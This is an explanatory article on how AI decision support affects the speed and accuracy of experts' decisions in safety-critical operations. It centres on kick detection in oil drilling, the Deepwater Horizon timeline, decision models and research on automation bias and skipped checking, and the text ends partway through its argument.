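# Effects of AI decision support on the speed and accuracy of decisions in safety-critical operations

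## A kick in a well, and what software advice can change

Decision support is software that informs or advises a person who keeps the final decision. In safety-critical operations, that person may be a pilot choosing an airport to divert to, a control-room operator facing a plant alarm, a doctor with an unstable patient, or a driller whose well has begun to flow. They all have limited time and can do harm by acting on a wrong reading of the situation. Software that describes the situation or recommends an action should save them time, but it is harder to say how they would have used that time. Some of it may have been wasted on fumbling, and some may have been spent checking, which here means looking at evidence other than the advice before acting on it.

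Drilling is a good first case because the urgent decision is simple to state (close the well or carry on) and drillers already have a standard check that takes a known number of minutes.

### How a well kicks

During drilling, pumps send a dense fluid called mud down the hollow drill pipe and out at the bit. The mud returns up the annulus, the ring-shaped space around the pipe, and runs into tanks on the rig called pits. The mud's weight holds back the fluids in the rock. A still column of density ρ and height h exerts a pressure of ρgh at its base, so mud of 1,500 kilograms per cubic metre exerts about 44 megapascals at 3,000 metres. That pressure has to stay above the pressure of the fluids in the rock and below the pressure at which the rock fractures. If the pressure falls too low, oil, gas or water flows from the rock into the well. This unplanned flow is called a kick, and an uncontrolled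 kick can become a blowout. If the pressure goes too high, the rock cracks, mud drains into it and the column drops, which may also cause a kick.

The driller cannot see the bottom of the well and has to infer its state from surface readings, mainly the flow out of the well compared with the flow in, the volume in the pits, and the pump pressure. A kick can change any of these readings, but so can harmless events.

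| What the driller sees | Why a kick would cause it | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| More mud flowing out than in | Fluid entering below pushes mud out above | Rock returning mud that it took up earlier; a swaying rig that disturbs the sensor |
| A gain in pit volume | The surplus mud collects in the pits | A transfer of mud from another tank |
| Falling pump pressure | Oil or gas lightens the column that the pumps push against | A hole in the drill pipe; a worn pump valve |
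| Suddenly faster drilling | The fluid pressure in the rock exceeds that of the mud | A softer formation |
| Gas in the returning mud | Gas is flowing in from the formation | Gas from the rock that the bit has just ground up |

A kick sometimes gives hardly any sign. BSEE's *Evaluation of Automated Well Safety and Early Kick Detection Technologies* (2015), a consultants' study for the US offshore safety regulator, cites an estimate that natural gas dissolves 10 to 100 times more readily in oil-based mud than in water-based mud. In oil-based mud, a gas kick can therefore stay dissolved most of the way up the well and come out of solution near the top, when the crew has very little time left.

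### From suspicion to a closed well

In *How to recognise a kick* (2016), Roberts, Flin and Cleland broke the driller's task into steps: suspecting a kick, checking for flow, shutting in the well and then killing it. They worked from well-control manuals, a five-day training course and the comments of three experts, each with more than 25 years in the industry.

For a flow check, the driller lifts the bit off the bottom, stops the pumps, directs whatever still comes out of the well into a small measuring tank, and notes the level every minute. Some mud drains from the lines at first, so the driller needs to know the rig's usual pattern, but the flow should then die away. If the well keeps flowing, the driller shuts it in. If it seems still, the driller must keep watching for at least 15 minutes, or 30 in a well with high pressure and temperature, so only a check that finds a kick can end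 sooner.

Shut-in means closing the well, normally by stopping the pumps and closing the blowout preventer, a stack of heavy valves that, in deep water, sits on the sea floor. Fluid keeps entering the well until the pressure inside matches the formation's pressure. The crew reads the pressures until they settle, then uses them to plan the kill. In the kill, they circulate the intruding fluid out under control and fill the well with mud heavy enough to keep more from entering.

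Experts rely on situation awareness throughout the task, which means noticing what is going on, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. Roberts and colleagues labelled the mental work in each step and counted 73 instances of perception, 59 of comprehension and 43 of anticipation. They concede that the counts may partly reflect how the manuals divide up the task, so the proportions deserve little weight. The content of the mental work is more useful. A driller interprets each reading against a mental picture of the well, including which fluids are where, what the pumps are doing, and whether anyone asked permission to move mud ten minutes ago. Depending on that picture, a gain of ten barrels can be alarming or routine.

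Even the experts disagreed about how to respond to that gain. Some would do a flow check at once, while others would first ask whether somebody had transferred mud. Roberts and colleagues put the question to three more experts, who all favoured the immediate flow check. Because competent people can disagree like this, drillers' decisions have to be scored against a standard fixed in advance, such as the known fault in a simulator. Otherwise two drillers can act differently and each claim to be right. Somebody also has to decide which of the two answers the software will recommend.

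### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, was preparing to leave the Macondo well in a safe state until a production facility could take over. Oil and gas reached the rig and exploded. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), 11 people died, 17 were seriously injured, and the well released a reported 4 million barrels. The cement at the bottom of the well had failed, and once the crew began to replace mud with seawater, the only physical barrier left was the blowout preventer, which was open. Closing it depended mainly on a person recognising the kick, the flow of oil and gas into the well, but the well flowed for almost an hour before anyone recognised it.

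The crew had tested the cement earlier that day. In a negative pressure test, the crew lowers the pressure in the well to what it will be after abandonment and watches for pressure building back up. They had bled the drill pipe to zero, but its pressure climbed to 1,400 pounds per square inch (psi). Roberts, Flin and Cleland (2015), in *'Everything was fine'*, reconstructed how the crew probably interpreted this. A toolpusher, the driller's supervisor, attributed it to a "bladder effect", in which heavy fluid above the preventer's rubber seal squeezes the fluid below it. If he had been right, the crew could have bled the pressure off, but they did not try this to test his explanation. They had no calculated figure for how much fluid should come out (3.5 barrels would have been acceptable, and about 15 came) and no written criterion for a failed test. An earlier pressure test had gone well,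 and the toolpusher was experienced and trusted. By 8 p.m. the company's representatives on the rig had declared the test a success.

This reconstruction needs some caution because several of the key people died, and Roberts and colleagues had to infer their reasoning from investigation reports and testimony. The instrument readings are more reliable. In the last hour, at 9.01 p.m., the drill-pipe pressure began to rise when it should have kept falling as light seawater replaced heavy mud. Between 9.08 and 9.14, with the pumps off, it rose by about 250 psi, apparently without anyone noticing. At 9.30 the crew stopped the pumps and spent about ten minutes trying to explain an odd difference between two pressures, apparently without doing a flow check or seriously considering a kick. At about 9.41, with mud coming up onto the rig floor, they closed the annular preventer, a rubber ring that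 squeezes shut around the pipe.

The crew's first attempt to seal the well failed because the well was flowing too hard. JPT, the journal of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, reports that the crew sealed it four minutes later with a pipe ram, a pair of steel blocks that close around the pipe. By then gas was already above the preventer, and nothing on the sea floor could hold it back. The first explosion came at 9.49.

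### Three clocks

Those times can be divided into three measures that the phrase "faster response" tends to conflate. Detection time runs from the first available sign until a person or device registers it. Measured from the pressure reversal at 9.01 until the pumps stopped, it was about 29 minutes. Decision time runs from the same first sign to the expert's choice, so it includes detection time, and was about 40 minutes. Execution time runs from the choice to the finished action and was about four minutes.

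An experiment may start timing at a different point. If participants receive a prepared case with the abnormal readings already on the screen, decision time begins when the case appears and includes little or no time spent searching for the problem. A saving of 30 seconds in such an experiment is therefore not equivalent to a saving of 30 seconds on a rig, and readers need to know when each study started timing before they compare results.

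Speeding up one step may also do little to shorten the whole response. A preventer that closed in half the time would have saved two minutes out of 44. An alarm at 9.01 could have saved nearly half an hour, but only if the crew had then thought of a kick, and they did not think of one at 9.30 with the evidence in front of them. Roberts and colleagues cite an earlier accident study that classed 67% of awareness errors in drilling as failures of perception, most of them failures to monitor or observe data. By that figure, help with noticing would address the most common kind of error. But the crew's failure in the final ten minutes before they closed the well was one of understanding, which a louder alarm would do little to fix.

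### Where support enters the sequence

An alert draws the driller's attention to a reading before the driller suspects a kick, but the driller must still work out what the reading means. Rigs have long had such alerts. BSEE describes systems that add up the pit volumes and raise an alarm when the total differs from what the crew expects. On the Deepwater Horizon, the driller had to set the alarm limits by hand and could switch the alarms off.

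A diagnosis comes after the driller suspects a kick and before the flow check. The software does some of the interpreting and shows "influx" or "mud transfer" on the screen. A recommended action, such as "do a flow check" or "shut in now", comes one step later, when the driller chooses what to do. Both are recommendations because each supplies an answer. A chart that plots expected against measured pressure only organises information, and the driller still has to interpret it and decide what to do.

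Some systems can detect an influx and raise the pressure in the well until the flow stops, without a command from the driller. Strictly speaking, this is no longer decision support, because the driller doesn't make the final decision. BSEE recommends such systems as a supplement to ordinary well control, not a substitute for it.

The later in the sequence the software acts, the more time it can save and the more checking it can displace. After an alert, the driller still has to work out what the reading means, but a diagnosis of "mud transfer" gives the driller a reason to skip the flow check, which saves 15 minutes whether or not the diagnosis is right. Software is also limited by the instruments that supply its data. From about 9.10 that evening, the Deepwater Horizon's crew sent the returning fluid overboard, bypassing the pits and one of the rig's two flow meters. A diagnostic program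 using the same sensors would have had to rely on much the same pressure readings as the crew.

### When the advice is right, and when it is wrong

Advice can be right or wrong, and the expert can accept or reject it. Take a driller who sees the pits gain ten barrels.

Suppose first that the well is kicking and the software displays "influx". If the driller accepts the warning and shuts in the well, correct advice has led to a correct decision. If the driller attributes the warning to a mud transfer earlier in the shift and keeps drilling, the kick grows. Rejecting correct advice in this way is called underreliance.

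Suppose the well is kicking and the software displays "mud transfer". A driller who believes it and keeps drilling has accepted wrong advice, which is overreliance. Another driller calls the person in charge of the pits, learns that nobody has moved any mud, does a flow check and closes the well. That driller has rejected wrong advice, but it took a few minutes. If a study measured only time, the second driller would score worse.

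Two further terms classify errors by what the expert failed to check. A commission error means following wrong advice despite available evidence against it. The driller who accepted "mud transfer" commits one if the flow meter showed more mud coming out than going in. If every instrument reading was consistent with the software's advice, the driller still relied on wrong advice but did not commit a commission error, because no available evidence contradicted it. An omission error means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a driller who has come to rely on the alarm to monitor the pits misses a 12-barrel gain because the alarm limit is 20 barrels. Omission errors fit the four outcomes only if silence counts as advice that all is well, and drillers with a reliable alarm may well come to treat it that way. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice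 instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself, can produce both kinds of error.

The Deepwater Horizon's crew got a confident but wrong explanation from a source they trusted, and did not use the means they had to test it. They had no diagnostic software, so human advice can evidently mislead experts without automation. A fair comparison is therefore between experts who use software and experts as they actually work, which includes taking advice from colleagues.

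### The price of a false shut-in

A missed kick can destroy a rig, but shutting in a sound well also causes delay and carries risks. Drilling stops, and the pipe stops turning in a hole where it may stick. The crew must then read and interpret the pressures before they can reopen the well. If they mistake trapped pressure for a kick and pump heavier mud, they may fracture the rock and lose the mud column that was protecting them. Because of these drawbacks, the sequence that Roberts and colleagues set out has the driller carry on drilling and keep watching when gas in the mud is the only sign of a kick.

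The rarity of kicks makes the problem worse. BSEE reports 3.45 losses of well control per 1,000 wells drilled in the US Gulf of Mexico. Kicks are more common than that, because crews stop most of them in time, but harmless odd readings are even more common. Suppose, for illustration, that one odd reading in 500 comes from a kick, and that a program catches 95% of kicks but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless readings. It would then raise about five false alarms for every real one. A crew that shut in the well each time would lose a lot of drilling time, and a crew that learned to discount the program might ignore a warning of a real kick. Any measure of correctness therefore has to count false shut-ins as well as missed kicks. Otherwise, software could score perfectly by always recommending a shut-in.

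People who decide sooner on the same evidence generally make more errors. This is called the speed-accuracy trade-off, and people who study decision support disagree about whether advice can avoid it. Some think good advice lets experts decide sooner without more errors, because it brings them evidence they would otherwise have to look for. Sceptics think that most of the time saved comes from skipping checks, and that this loss stays hidden until the advice is wrong. Others think the result depends on the form of the support, so an alert, a chart and a ready-made answer can affect the same expert quite differently. A fourth view is that when the outcome depends on minutes, the urgent step should be automatic and people should keep the judgements that can wait.

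## The case that advice lets experts decide sooner without more errors

Those who think advice can save time without adding errors start from the cost of delay. A kicking well keeps flowing while the driller works out what is happening and closes the preventer, so the crew ends up with

influx volume = volume at detection + flow rate × delay

Suppose that 1 cubic metre of fluid has entered the well when somebody detects the kick, and that fluid keeps entering at a constant 0.5 cubic metres a minute. The total influx is 3 cubic metres if the crew needs four more minutes to close the well, and 2 cubic metres if they need two. In practice, the last minute of delay usually lets in more fluid than the first, because the oil or gas that has already entered lightens the column of mud.

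The extra cubic metre matters because it raises the pressure in the well. In a hole 8.5 inches wide with 5-inch drill pipe inside, a cubic metre of gas fills about 42 metres of the annulus. If the gas weighs 250 kilograms per cubic metre and the mud it displaces weighs 1,500, the pressure at the top of the closed well rises by about half a megapascal, and the rock above the gas has to withstand the increase. *Safety & Well Control*, a glossary from the vendor GA Drilling, defines a well's kick tolerance as the largest influx that a crew can shut in and circulate out without fracturing the weakest formation. If the tolerance is 2.5 cubic metres, the crew that took two minutes can circulate the kick out safely, but the crew that took four may fracture the rock. The margin can be even smaller in high-pressure wells. Offshore's *Refining kick detection in HPHT drilling projects* cites studies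 that call for detecting gas influxes of five barrels (0.8 cubic metres) or less.

The benefit of a quick decision depends on the flow rate, though. At 0.05 cubic metres a minute, two minutes of delay add less than a barrel of influx, so the driller has time for a flow check. Delay matters most in a fast kick, which often also has the clearest signs.

### How speed and accuracy can rise together

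Saving two minutes is little use if the driller then misreads more wells. Good advice may avoid this trade-off between speed and accuracy by adding evidence. The drift-diffusion model, a standard model in psychology developed by Roger Ratcliff, shows how much difference this could make. *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* recommends such models because they account for speed and accuracy together.

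In the model, a decision depends on a running total of evidence. For a driller choosing between "kick" and "no kick", the total starts at zero, each new reading pushes it up or down, partly at random, and the driller decides when it reaches +a or −a. A higher threshold a therefore means more caution. The drift rate v is the average speed at which the total moves towards the right answer, and it depends on how clear the signs are and how well the driller reads them. *Distinct mechanisms mediate speed-accuracy adjustments in cortico-subthalamic networks* gives the usual account of hurrying, in which people lower the threshold and respond on less evidence.

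If the noise has a size of 1 and the driller starts with no leaning either way, then

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as av grows. The units of time are arbitrary, so only the comparisons between times mean anything.

| Situation | v | a | Correct decisions | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
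| No advice | 1 | 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| No advice, less caution | 1 | 2/3 | 79.1% | 0.39 |
| Advice, same caution | 1.5 | 1 | 95.3% | 0.60 |
| Advice, less caution | 1.5 | 2/3 | 88.1% | 0.34 |

Without advice, a driller who lowers the threshold faces the usual trade-off between speed and accuracy, saving about half the time but making nine more errors in every hundred decisions. Advice that raises v from 1 to 1.5 makes the same driller faster and more accurate without changing the threshold.

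Software could plausibly raise v. A program can combine five readings that a driller would have looked at one by one, and it can correct a flow reading for the sway of the rig. Oil & Gas Journal's *Kick-prediction framework predicts offshore loss of well control* describes an algorithm that combines live measurements with drillers' written memos. If a memo records a mud transfer, the software already has information that a driller trying to explain a pit gain would otherwise have to call colleagues to get.

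In the last row of the table, which is awkward for proponents, the driller has good advice and also lowers the threshold by a third. Accuracy is the same as without advice, and the mean time falls by more than half. Researchers who measured only accuracy and time would conclude that the time saving had no downside, but the driller has become less cautious and would have been right seven percentage points more often with the original threshold. The harm would show up when the advice misleads. If bad advice lowers v to 0.5, a driller who kept the threshold at 1 is right 73.1% of the time, and one who lowered it to 2/3 is right 66.1% of the time.

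Proponents reasonably reply that lowering the threshold may be the right thing to do. When another half a cubic metre of fluid enters the well each minute, a driller who is more accurate than necessary can sensibly give up some accuracy to decide sooner. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the advice is wrong and how serious a missed kick or a false shut-in would be, and the formulas include neither.

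*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports an experiment with a result similar to the last row. Participants were recruited online, and the experiment varied when they saw the advice. Among participants who had advice and no time pressure, accuracy was similar in every group. Those who saw the advice before giving any answer were quicker, but they also accepted wrong advice more often.

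### Tests of the mechanism

The model shows that advice could make people both faster and more accurate, but experiments are needed to test whether it does. In Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues' *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, 24 people, mostly in their early twenties and none recruited as experts, judged whether two aircraft on crossing paths would come too close. Each made 2,400 decisions, half with advice that was right nine times in ten, about as often as the participants were right by themselves. They had up to eight seconds for each pair, timed from when the aircraft appeared.

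Participants were right 94% of the time with correct advice and 73% of the time with wrong advice, compared with 89% on matching cases without advice in both conditions. Weighted by how often the advice was right, accuracy with advice was about 92%, so the advice reduced errors overall. But it did not save time, as correct answers took 2.08 seconds with correct advice, compared with 2.03 without advice, and 2.48 seconds with wrong advice, compared with 2.02.

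Strickland and colleagues explain this with a model related to the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for each of the two possible answers builds up separately and the first to reach its threshold is chosen. Their participants' thresholds barely changed, so there was little sign of reduced caution. The advice mainly slowed the buildup of evidence for the answer it contradicted, and did much less to speed it up for the answer it supported. When the advice was correct, the right answer reached its threshold at about the usual time, and the wrong one got there first less often. Wrong advice slowed the right answer, which explains both the extra errors and the delay.

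This result supports only half of the proponents' case, but two features of the experiment may have hidden a saving in time. Participants knew that accepting wrong advice would cost them far more of their bonus than rejecting correct advice, so they had a strong reason to check for themselves. Both aircraft were also in plain view, which left little to search for. Strickland and colleagues expect advice to save time where it reliably shows people where to look, and a driller with several screens of readings has much more to search. On that reasoning, software for drillers would save more time by pointing to the abnormal reading than by naming the answer.

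Advice can also affect where the running total starts. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) report two experiments, each with 46 lay participants, who looked at X-rays and agreed or disagreed with advice about whether a bone was broken. Participants answered more slowly when they believed the advice came from AI rather than people, by 90 milliseconds in the first experiment and 47 in the second. In the fitted models, this delay came from higher thresholds, so AI advice made these participants slightly more careful than human advice did. But they also started out closer to agreeing than to disagreeing, whoever the adviser was, and that effect was 5 to 30 times larger. Some leaning was sensible, because the advice was right in 60 to 67% of cases, but starting closer to agreement saves just as much time when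 the advice is wrong. Participants always had advice, so the experiments cannot show whether it made them faster than working alone.

These were all choices made in a few seconds by people with no professional stake in the answer. A driller's decision takes minutes, and a driller who is unsure can get better evidence from a flow check, an option the simple model leaves out. The model is useful for showing what a good result would have to be, but evidence from drilling is needed to tell whether drillers get that result.

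### How early the software detects a kick

Much of the work on kick detection concerns connections, the pauses in which the crew stops the pumps and adds a length of pipe. The pressure at the bottom of the well drops when the pumps stop, which may let a kick begin, and at the same moment mud drains back from the surface lines and looks like one. At least 25% of influxes in deepwater wells happen during connections, according to JPT's *Next-Generation Kick Detection During Connections*, and few deepwater-rig contractors use alarms then. (GA Drilling cites an industry study that puts the share of all kicks at about 70%.)

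Shell developed a program for these pauses called IDAPS, short for influx detection at pumps stop. Shell's engineers reported in slides on the SPE Gulf Coast Section website that IDAPS missed no kicks, raised one false alarm per 195 connections, and gave a confirmed alarm in as little as 84 seconds. At the flow rate in the earlier example, 0.7 cubic metres would enter the well in that time, just under the five-barrel limit. If a rig adds pipe in 30-metre lengths, the crew would get one false alarm in nearly six kilometres of drilling, which they could tolerate.

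These are good figures for a detector, but 84 seconds is the best case, and it covers only the time until the alarm sounds, before the driller has decided anything. The summary slide also omits the number of kicks, and catching all of three would be much weaker evidence than catching all of thirty. Shell's only findings about people were that rig teams now take the alarms seriously, and that engineers in an onshore centre check the connections the program flags by comparing plots of recent ones. The onshore checking helps the proponents' case, because somebody still checks and the driller need not spend time on it.

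Another group of developers compared its software with the existing practice, in which an engineer sets alarm limits by hand and judges each connection by experience. *Automated Alarms for Smart Flowback Fingerprinting and Early Kick Detection* claims that the software can detect a kick up to one connection earlier. That could be about an hour on a rig drilling 30 metres an hour with 30-metre lengths of pipe. But "up to" describes the best case, and the comparison is only between two ways of raising an alarm. A driller might act on the earlier alarm at once, or might put it down to harmless flow and wait for the next connection.

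Some advocates go further. At a 2013 industry conference, John-Morten Godhavn of the Norwegian oil company Statoil presented test results for automatic well control and argued that it finds small influxes a driller cannot see and eliminates human misinterpretation, Drilling Contractor reported. Software may well detect smaller influxes than a driller can see, but if a person makes the final decision, they can still misinterpret the alarm.

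Buyers have no common standard for judging any of these claims. According to SPE, Brian Tarr, who led Shell's work on well-control technology, complained that industry requirements for kick detection call for a measurement but don't specify how accurate it must be.

### Drillers under stress, and assisted detection in the field

JPT's *Automation Reduces Human Error in Influx Detection and Well Control* comes closest to testing drillers. It covers stress tests of drillers and a system that helps them detect a kick, space out (move the drill pipe so that none of its thick joints sits where the preventer has to close) and prepare for shut-in. The system also adjusts its monitoring to well conditions to reduce false alarms. The stress tests were used to find out which parts of the operation needed automation.

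That is a sensible way to design a system, but it does not test whether the finished system helps. The abstract does not identify the company that ran the tests, reports no times or error rates, and describes no comparison between drillers with and without the system. Its stated objective is to "prove how automation helps mitigate human factors". Any time saved would probably come partly from faster execution, because help with spacing out lets a driller close the well sooner after deciding to.

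JPT's *Smart Kick Detection* describes a system that an oil company, a rig contractor and an equipment supplier jointly developed and field-tested. They wanted to help people identify and stop an influx (a kick) without delay, as a first step towards automating well control. They distinguished three kinds of operation (drilling or circulating, making connections, and moving pipe in or out of the well) because drillers detect kicks differently in each. The abstract covers development, deployment and field testing but gives no measured response time, comparison group or count of drillers' correct decisions. Field tests are poorly suited to producing such a count because kicks are rare and nobody will deliberately cause one.

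### Warnings an hour ahead

If software could predict a kick before it began, the conflict between speed and checking might largely disappear. In *Artificial intelligence increases drilling efficiency, certainty*, the consultants Kozak, Alcala and colleagues (2021) describe pilots of a tool that their firm, Boston Consulting Group, developed with clients. The tool shows warnings and suggested actions on a monitor in the driller's cabin. They report that over more than 20 wells it predicted 80 to 90% of kicks an hour ahead, and that 60 to 70% of its warnings came before a real kick.

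On these figures, ten kicks would produce about 13 warnings, of which four or five would be false. That is far better than the five false alarms for every real one in the earlier illustration, and an hour is plenty of time to think. How a driller should check such a warning is less clear. A flow check wouldn't help, because the well isn't flowing yet. The driller would have to look at slower evidence, such as the trend in formation pressure, or trust the prediction.

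The precision is also hard to interpret. If a crew responds to a warning by using heavier mud and no kick follows, the warning may have been wrong or may have prevented the kick. Kozak and colleagues compared predictions with the kicks that occurred, but did not report how drillers responded, how long they took or how often they were right. The article's headline result, that drilling was 30% faster than on earlier wells, refers to the speed of the bit rather than of drillers' decisions.

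The newest claims involve much longer times. ADNOC, the Abu Dhabi state oil company, and the oilfield-services firm SLB have deployed an AI platform to monitor more than 120 rigs. The platform helps to cut incident response times by 4 to 12 hours, according to MarineLink's *ADNOC, SLB Deploy AI Platform to Manage Drilling Operations* (2026). That saving can't refer to shutting in a kicking well, which takes minutes, and the announcement includes no figure for correct decisions. The platform also reportedly lets each engineer support two or three times as many rigs, which may be efficient but leaves the engineer less time to question what the software shows about each one.

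### No controlled test with drillers

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published controlled test in which working drillers or well-control engineers made the same decisions with and without AI advice. The drilling evidence therefore supports the claim that software can detect kicks early, but does not show whether drillers who use it decide sooner and are right as often. The existing controlled comparisons come from other trades, mostly from simulated control rooms.

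Several recent studies are relevant to this question but don't test it directly. *PetroBench* (2026) tests language models on petroleum-engineering questions and times their answers, but no engineer is involved. In the short-answer tasks, Qwen3-Max, one of the steadier models, took up to 32 seconds to answer. In the earlier example, a quarter of a cubic metre of fluid would enter the well in that time.

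Planning tools have firmer timings. At a March 2026 forum held by IADC, the drilling contractors' trade association, a speaker described software that extracts the information needed for the driller's plan from a well programme in about two minutes, compared with 1.5 to 2 hours by hand. IADC's *DECQ12026 Proceedings* (2026) say that the developers applied it to seven wells. IADC's *DEC Q1 Tech Forum Explores the Role of AI* puts the accuracy of such plans at about 95%. An engineer will need more than two minutes to find the remaining errors, but can check for them before drilling starts.

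*Man vs machine* (Alyaev, Bratvold and colleagues, 2020) compared experts with an automatic decision system in a synthetic environment for geosteering, the job of guiding a well through a layer of rock. In one geosteering benchmark, such an algorithm outperformed 28 of 29 qualified participants. Results like that give proponents good reason to think the software could contribute something useful, which in the drift-diffusion model would mean a higher drift rate (v). But the people in these comparisons competed against the algorithm, so the results don't show how well they would have done with its advice or whether they would have spotted its mistakes.

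Whether advice lets experts decide sooner without more errors is becoming a practical question, because developers are already moving from alerts to recommendations. Whitfield reports in *Generative and agentic AI solutions unlock new insights for drilling* that SLB and others are applying AI agents that suggest next steps to drillers. One developer, Viswanath Avasarala of DeepIQ, warns in the same article that an answer can look impressive but be inaccurate if deep knowledge of the field is missing.

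A proper test looks feasible. *Analyzing expert decision-making in geosteering* (Cheraghi, Alyaev and colleagues, 2025) drew on a large controlled experiment with experts, so specialists will take part in such studies. For *Assessment of eye tracking technology in well control operations* (2023), a study commissioned by IOGP, the oil and gas producers' association, experienced drilling professionals wore eye-tracking equipment while they worked through well-control scenarios in a realistic simulator. If a diagnostic program were added to the simulator, researchers could time each decision, score it against the known fault, and see whether the driller looked at the flow meter before accepting the program's diagnosis of "mud transfer".

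## The case that the time saved is checking left undone

Sceptics think AI advice speeds up decisions mainly because it replaces the search for evidence. A driller who accepts the software's suggestion of "mud transfer" without first checking the flow meter decides sooner. Skipping that check does harm only when the software is wrong.

### Where the idea came from

The argument is about thirty years old and predates today's AI. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trace it to two lines of research from the 1990s. One concerned operators who monitor automatic equipment and come to check it too little, which researchers called complacency. The other concerned people who receive advice, and it was here that Mosier and Skitka (1996) introduced the term automation bias. An early NASA report, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision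 Maker?*, counted the commission errors participants made, from none to six, in a study of two-person crews.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) suggested that people may make these errors because they don't look for other evidence, or because they have it but give it too little weight. Only those who don't look save the time that looking takes. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) later joined the two lines of research, treating complacency and most automation bias as failures of attention that depend on the person, the situation and the system.

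### How advice could displace checking

The simplest possibility is that advice ends the search for an explanation early. A driller without software checks one reading after another until one explanation fits. If the software suggests "mud transfer" at the start, the driller already has an explanation that fits the pit gain, and checking the remaining readings may seem redundant.

Advice can also weaken a check that the driller still carries out. The driller looks at the flow meter, as trained, but expects a normal reading and doesn't notice an abnormal one. This saves little time, and a record of where the driller looked wouldn't reveal the mistake.

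A decision aid's good record can also make checking seem a poor use of time. Whenever a driller checks a correct diagnosis, the check proves unnecessary. Onnasch and Wickens (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, note that operators sometimes over-rely on automation because it worked properly for a long time before its first failure. Manzey and colleagues describe a loop in which people check a little less, nothing bad happens, and they check less again. Checking less in this way can be a sensible choice rather than a lapse of attention.

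### When a check is worth the delay

Checking pays if

p × d × H > C

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that the check would reveal the error, H is the harm that catching it would avoid, and C is the cost of the delay.

Invented figures for the driller with the ten-barrel gain show when a check saves time. The software displays "mud transfer", and a flow check takes 15 minutes of rig time. Suppose the check exposes nine in ten wrong diagnoses, and a missed kick loses a week of rig time, or about 10,000 minutes. On average, the check then saves time only if the diagnosis is wrong more than once in 600 messages. The table shows the results for 1,000 such messages if drillers follow this rule.

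| How often "mud transfer" is wrong | Expected saving from one check | Does the driller check? | Kicks missed per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90 minutes | Yes | 1.0 |
| 1 in 700 | 13 minutes | No | 1.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 minutes | No | 1.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 minute | No | 0.1 |

Crews miss more kicks when the software is seven times as accurate, because it is just good enough for the driller to stop checking. It has to be ten times as accurate before they miss no more kicks than they did originally.

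Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* derives a similar result from a formal model. A person gains 1 from a correct decision and nothing from a wrong one, and can guarantee a correct decision by making an effort that reduces the gain by C, which is below one half. The person therefore makes the effort only when the machine's signal leaves a chance of error greater than C. Suppose C is 0.1. If the machine always leaves a 20% chance of error, the person always makes the effort and is always right. If it leaves an 8% chance, the person accepts its answer and is right 92% of the time. A perfect machine brings accuracy back to 100%. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that assuming effort guarantees the right answer exaggerates the dip in accuracy, and a driller's flow check is certainly fallible. But the table shows that accuracy still dips when the check fails one time in ten.

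The drillers who stop checking aren't being careless, because checking takes more time than it's worth to them. With software that is wrong once in 1,000 times, checking 1,000 messages would take 250 hours and prevent harm equivalent to about 150 hours. Repeating the decision doesn't change that comparison, because the time spent and the harm prevented grow together. But the company faces a much larger risk than any one driller. A driller who sees 20 such messages a year has about a 2% chance of missing a kick that year. A company with 50 such drillers has a 63% chance of at least one missed kick, compared with about 10% if they all checked.

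Whether checking is worthwhile also depends heavily on H, the average harm. Crews catch most missed kicks a little later, but a few become blowouts, and a driller who judges by experience will probably have seen only the milder cases. If the true average harm is ten times higher, the threshold falls to one wrong diagnosis in 6,000, and checking is worthwhile again. A driller who has stopped checking may also fail to notice if p changes, for example after a sensor drifts or a software update introduces a fault.

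People act on their own estimates of these quantities. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes models in which reliance depends on how often people think the system is right, how often they think they are right themselves, and what is at stake. It adds that people may accept an answer without verifying it when a task demands more time or thought than they have. In the formula, a driller has a higher C when busy, and so might check a diagnosis on a quiet shift but accept it unchecked when three other things are going wrong.

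### A record of what operators opened

To test the sceptics' claim, researchers need to record what people check. Manzey and colleagues did this with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. They trained 56 engineering students, all new to the system, for a day, which made them competent but not expert. Each reading stayed hidden until a participant clicked on it, then appeared for ten seconds. The log therefore recorded which readings each person had opened before accepting a diagnosis, and the researchers had worked out in advance which ones were needed to confirm that diagnosis.

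One group worked without an aid. The other three got the same automated diagnoses but different amounts of help with the repair. The study measured the time from the alarm to the correct repair order. Participants with the aid were faster and diagnosed almost every fault correctly, compared with about 91% in the unaided group. While the aid was right, they also did most of the essential checking, opening 93.5% of the necessary readings on average. Over three 40-minute blocks, they opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary, but no fewer of the necessary ones.

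Participants showed some sign of accepting the aid's diagnosis hurriedly. Those whose aid would also carry out the repair took 20.9 seconds on average, compared with 28.3 and 28.5 in the other aided groups, although all three groups received the same diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues attribute this to less checking. On the hardest faults, the faster group skipped more of the necessary steps, mostly the active tests that would have distinguished two similar faults. But the other groups had to enter the repair themselves, so part of the difference may be time spent on menus.

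After 18 correct diagnoses in a row, the aid gave a wrong one. Of the 42 participants with an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, although they had been warned in training that the aid could err and told to check. In the unaided group, 13 of 14 identified the same fault correctly.

Only seven of those 18 had skipped a necessary reading. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. Participants who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they did when the aid was right, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. This suggests that many of those who missed it opened the readings without properly checking them.

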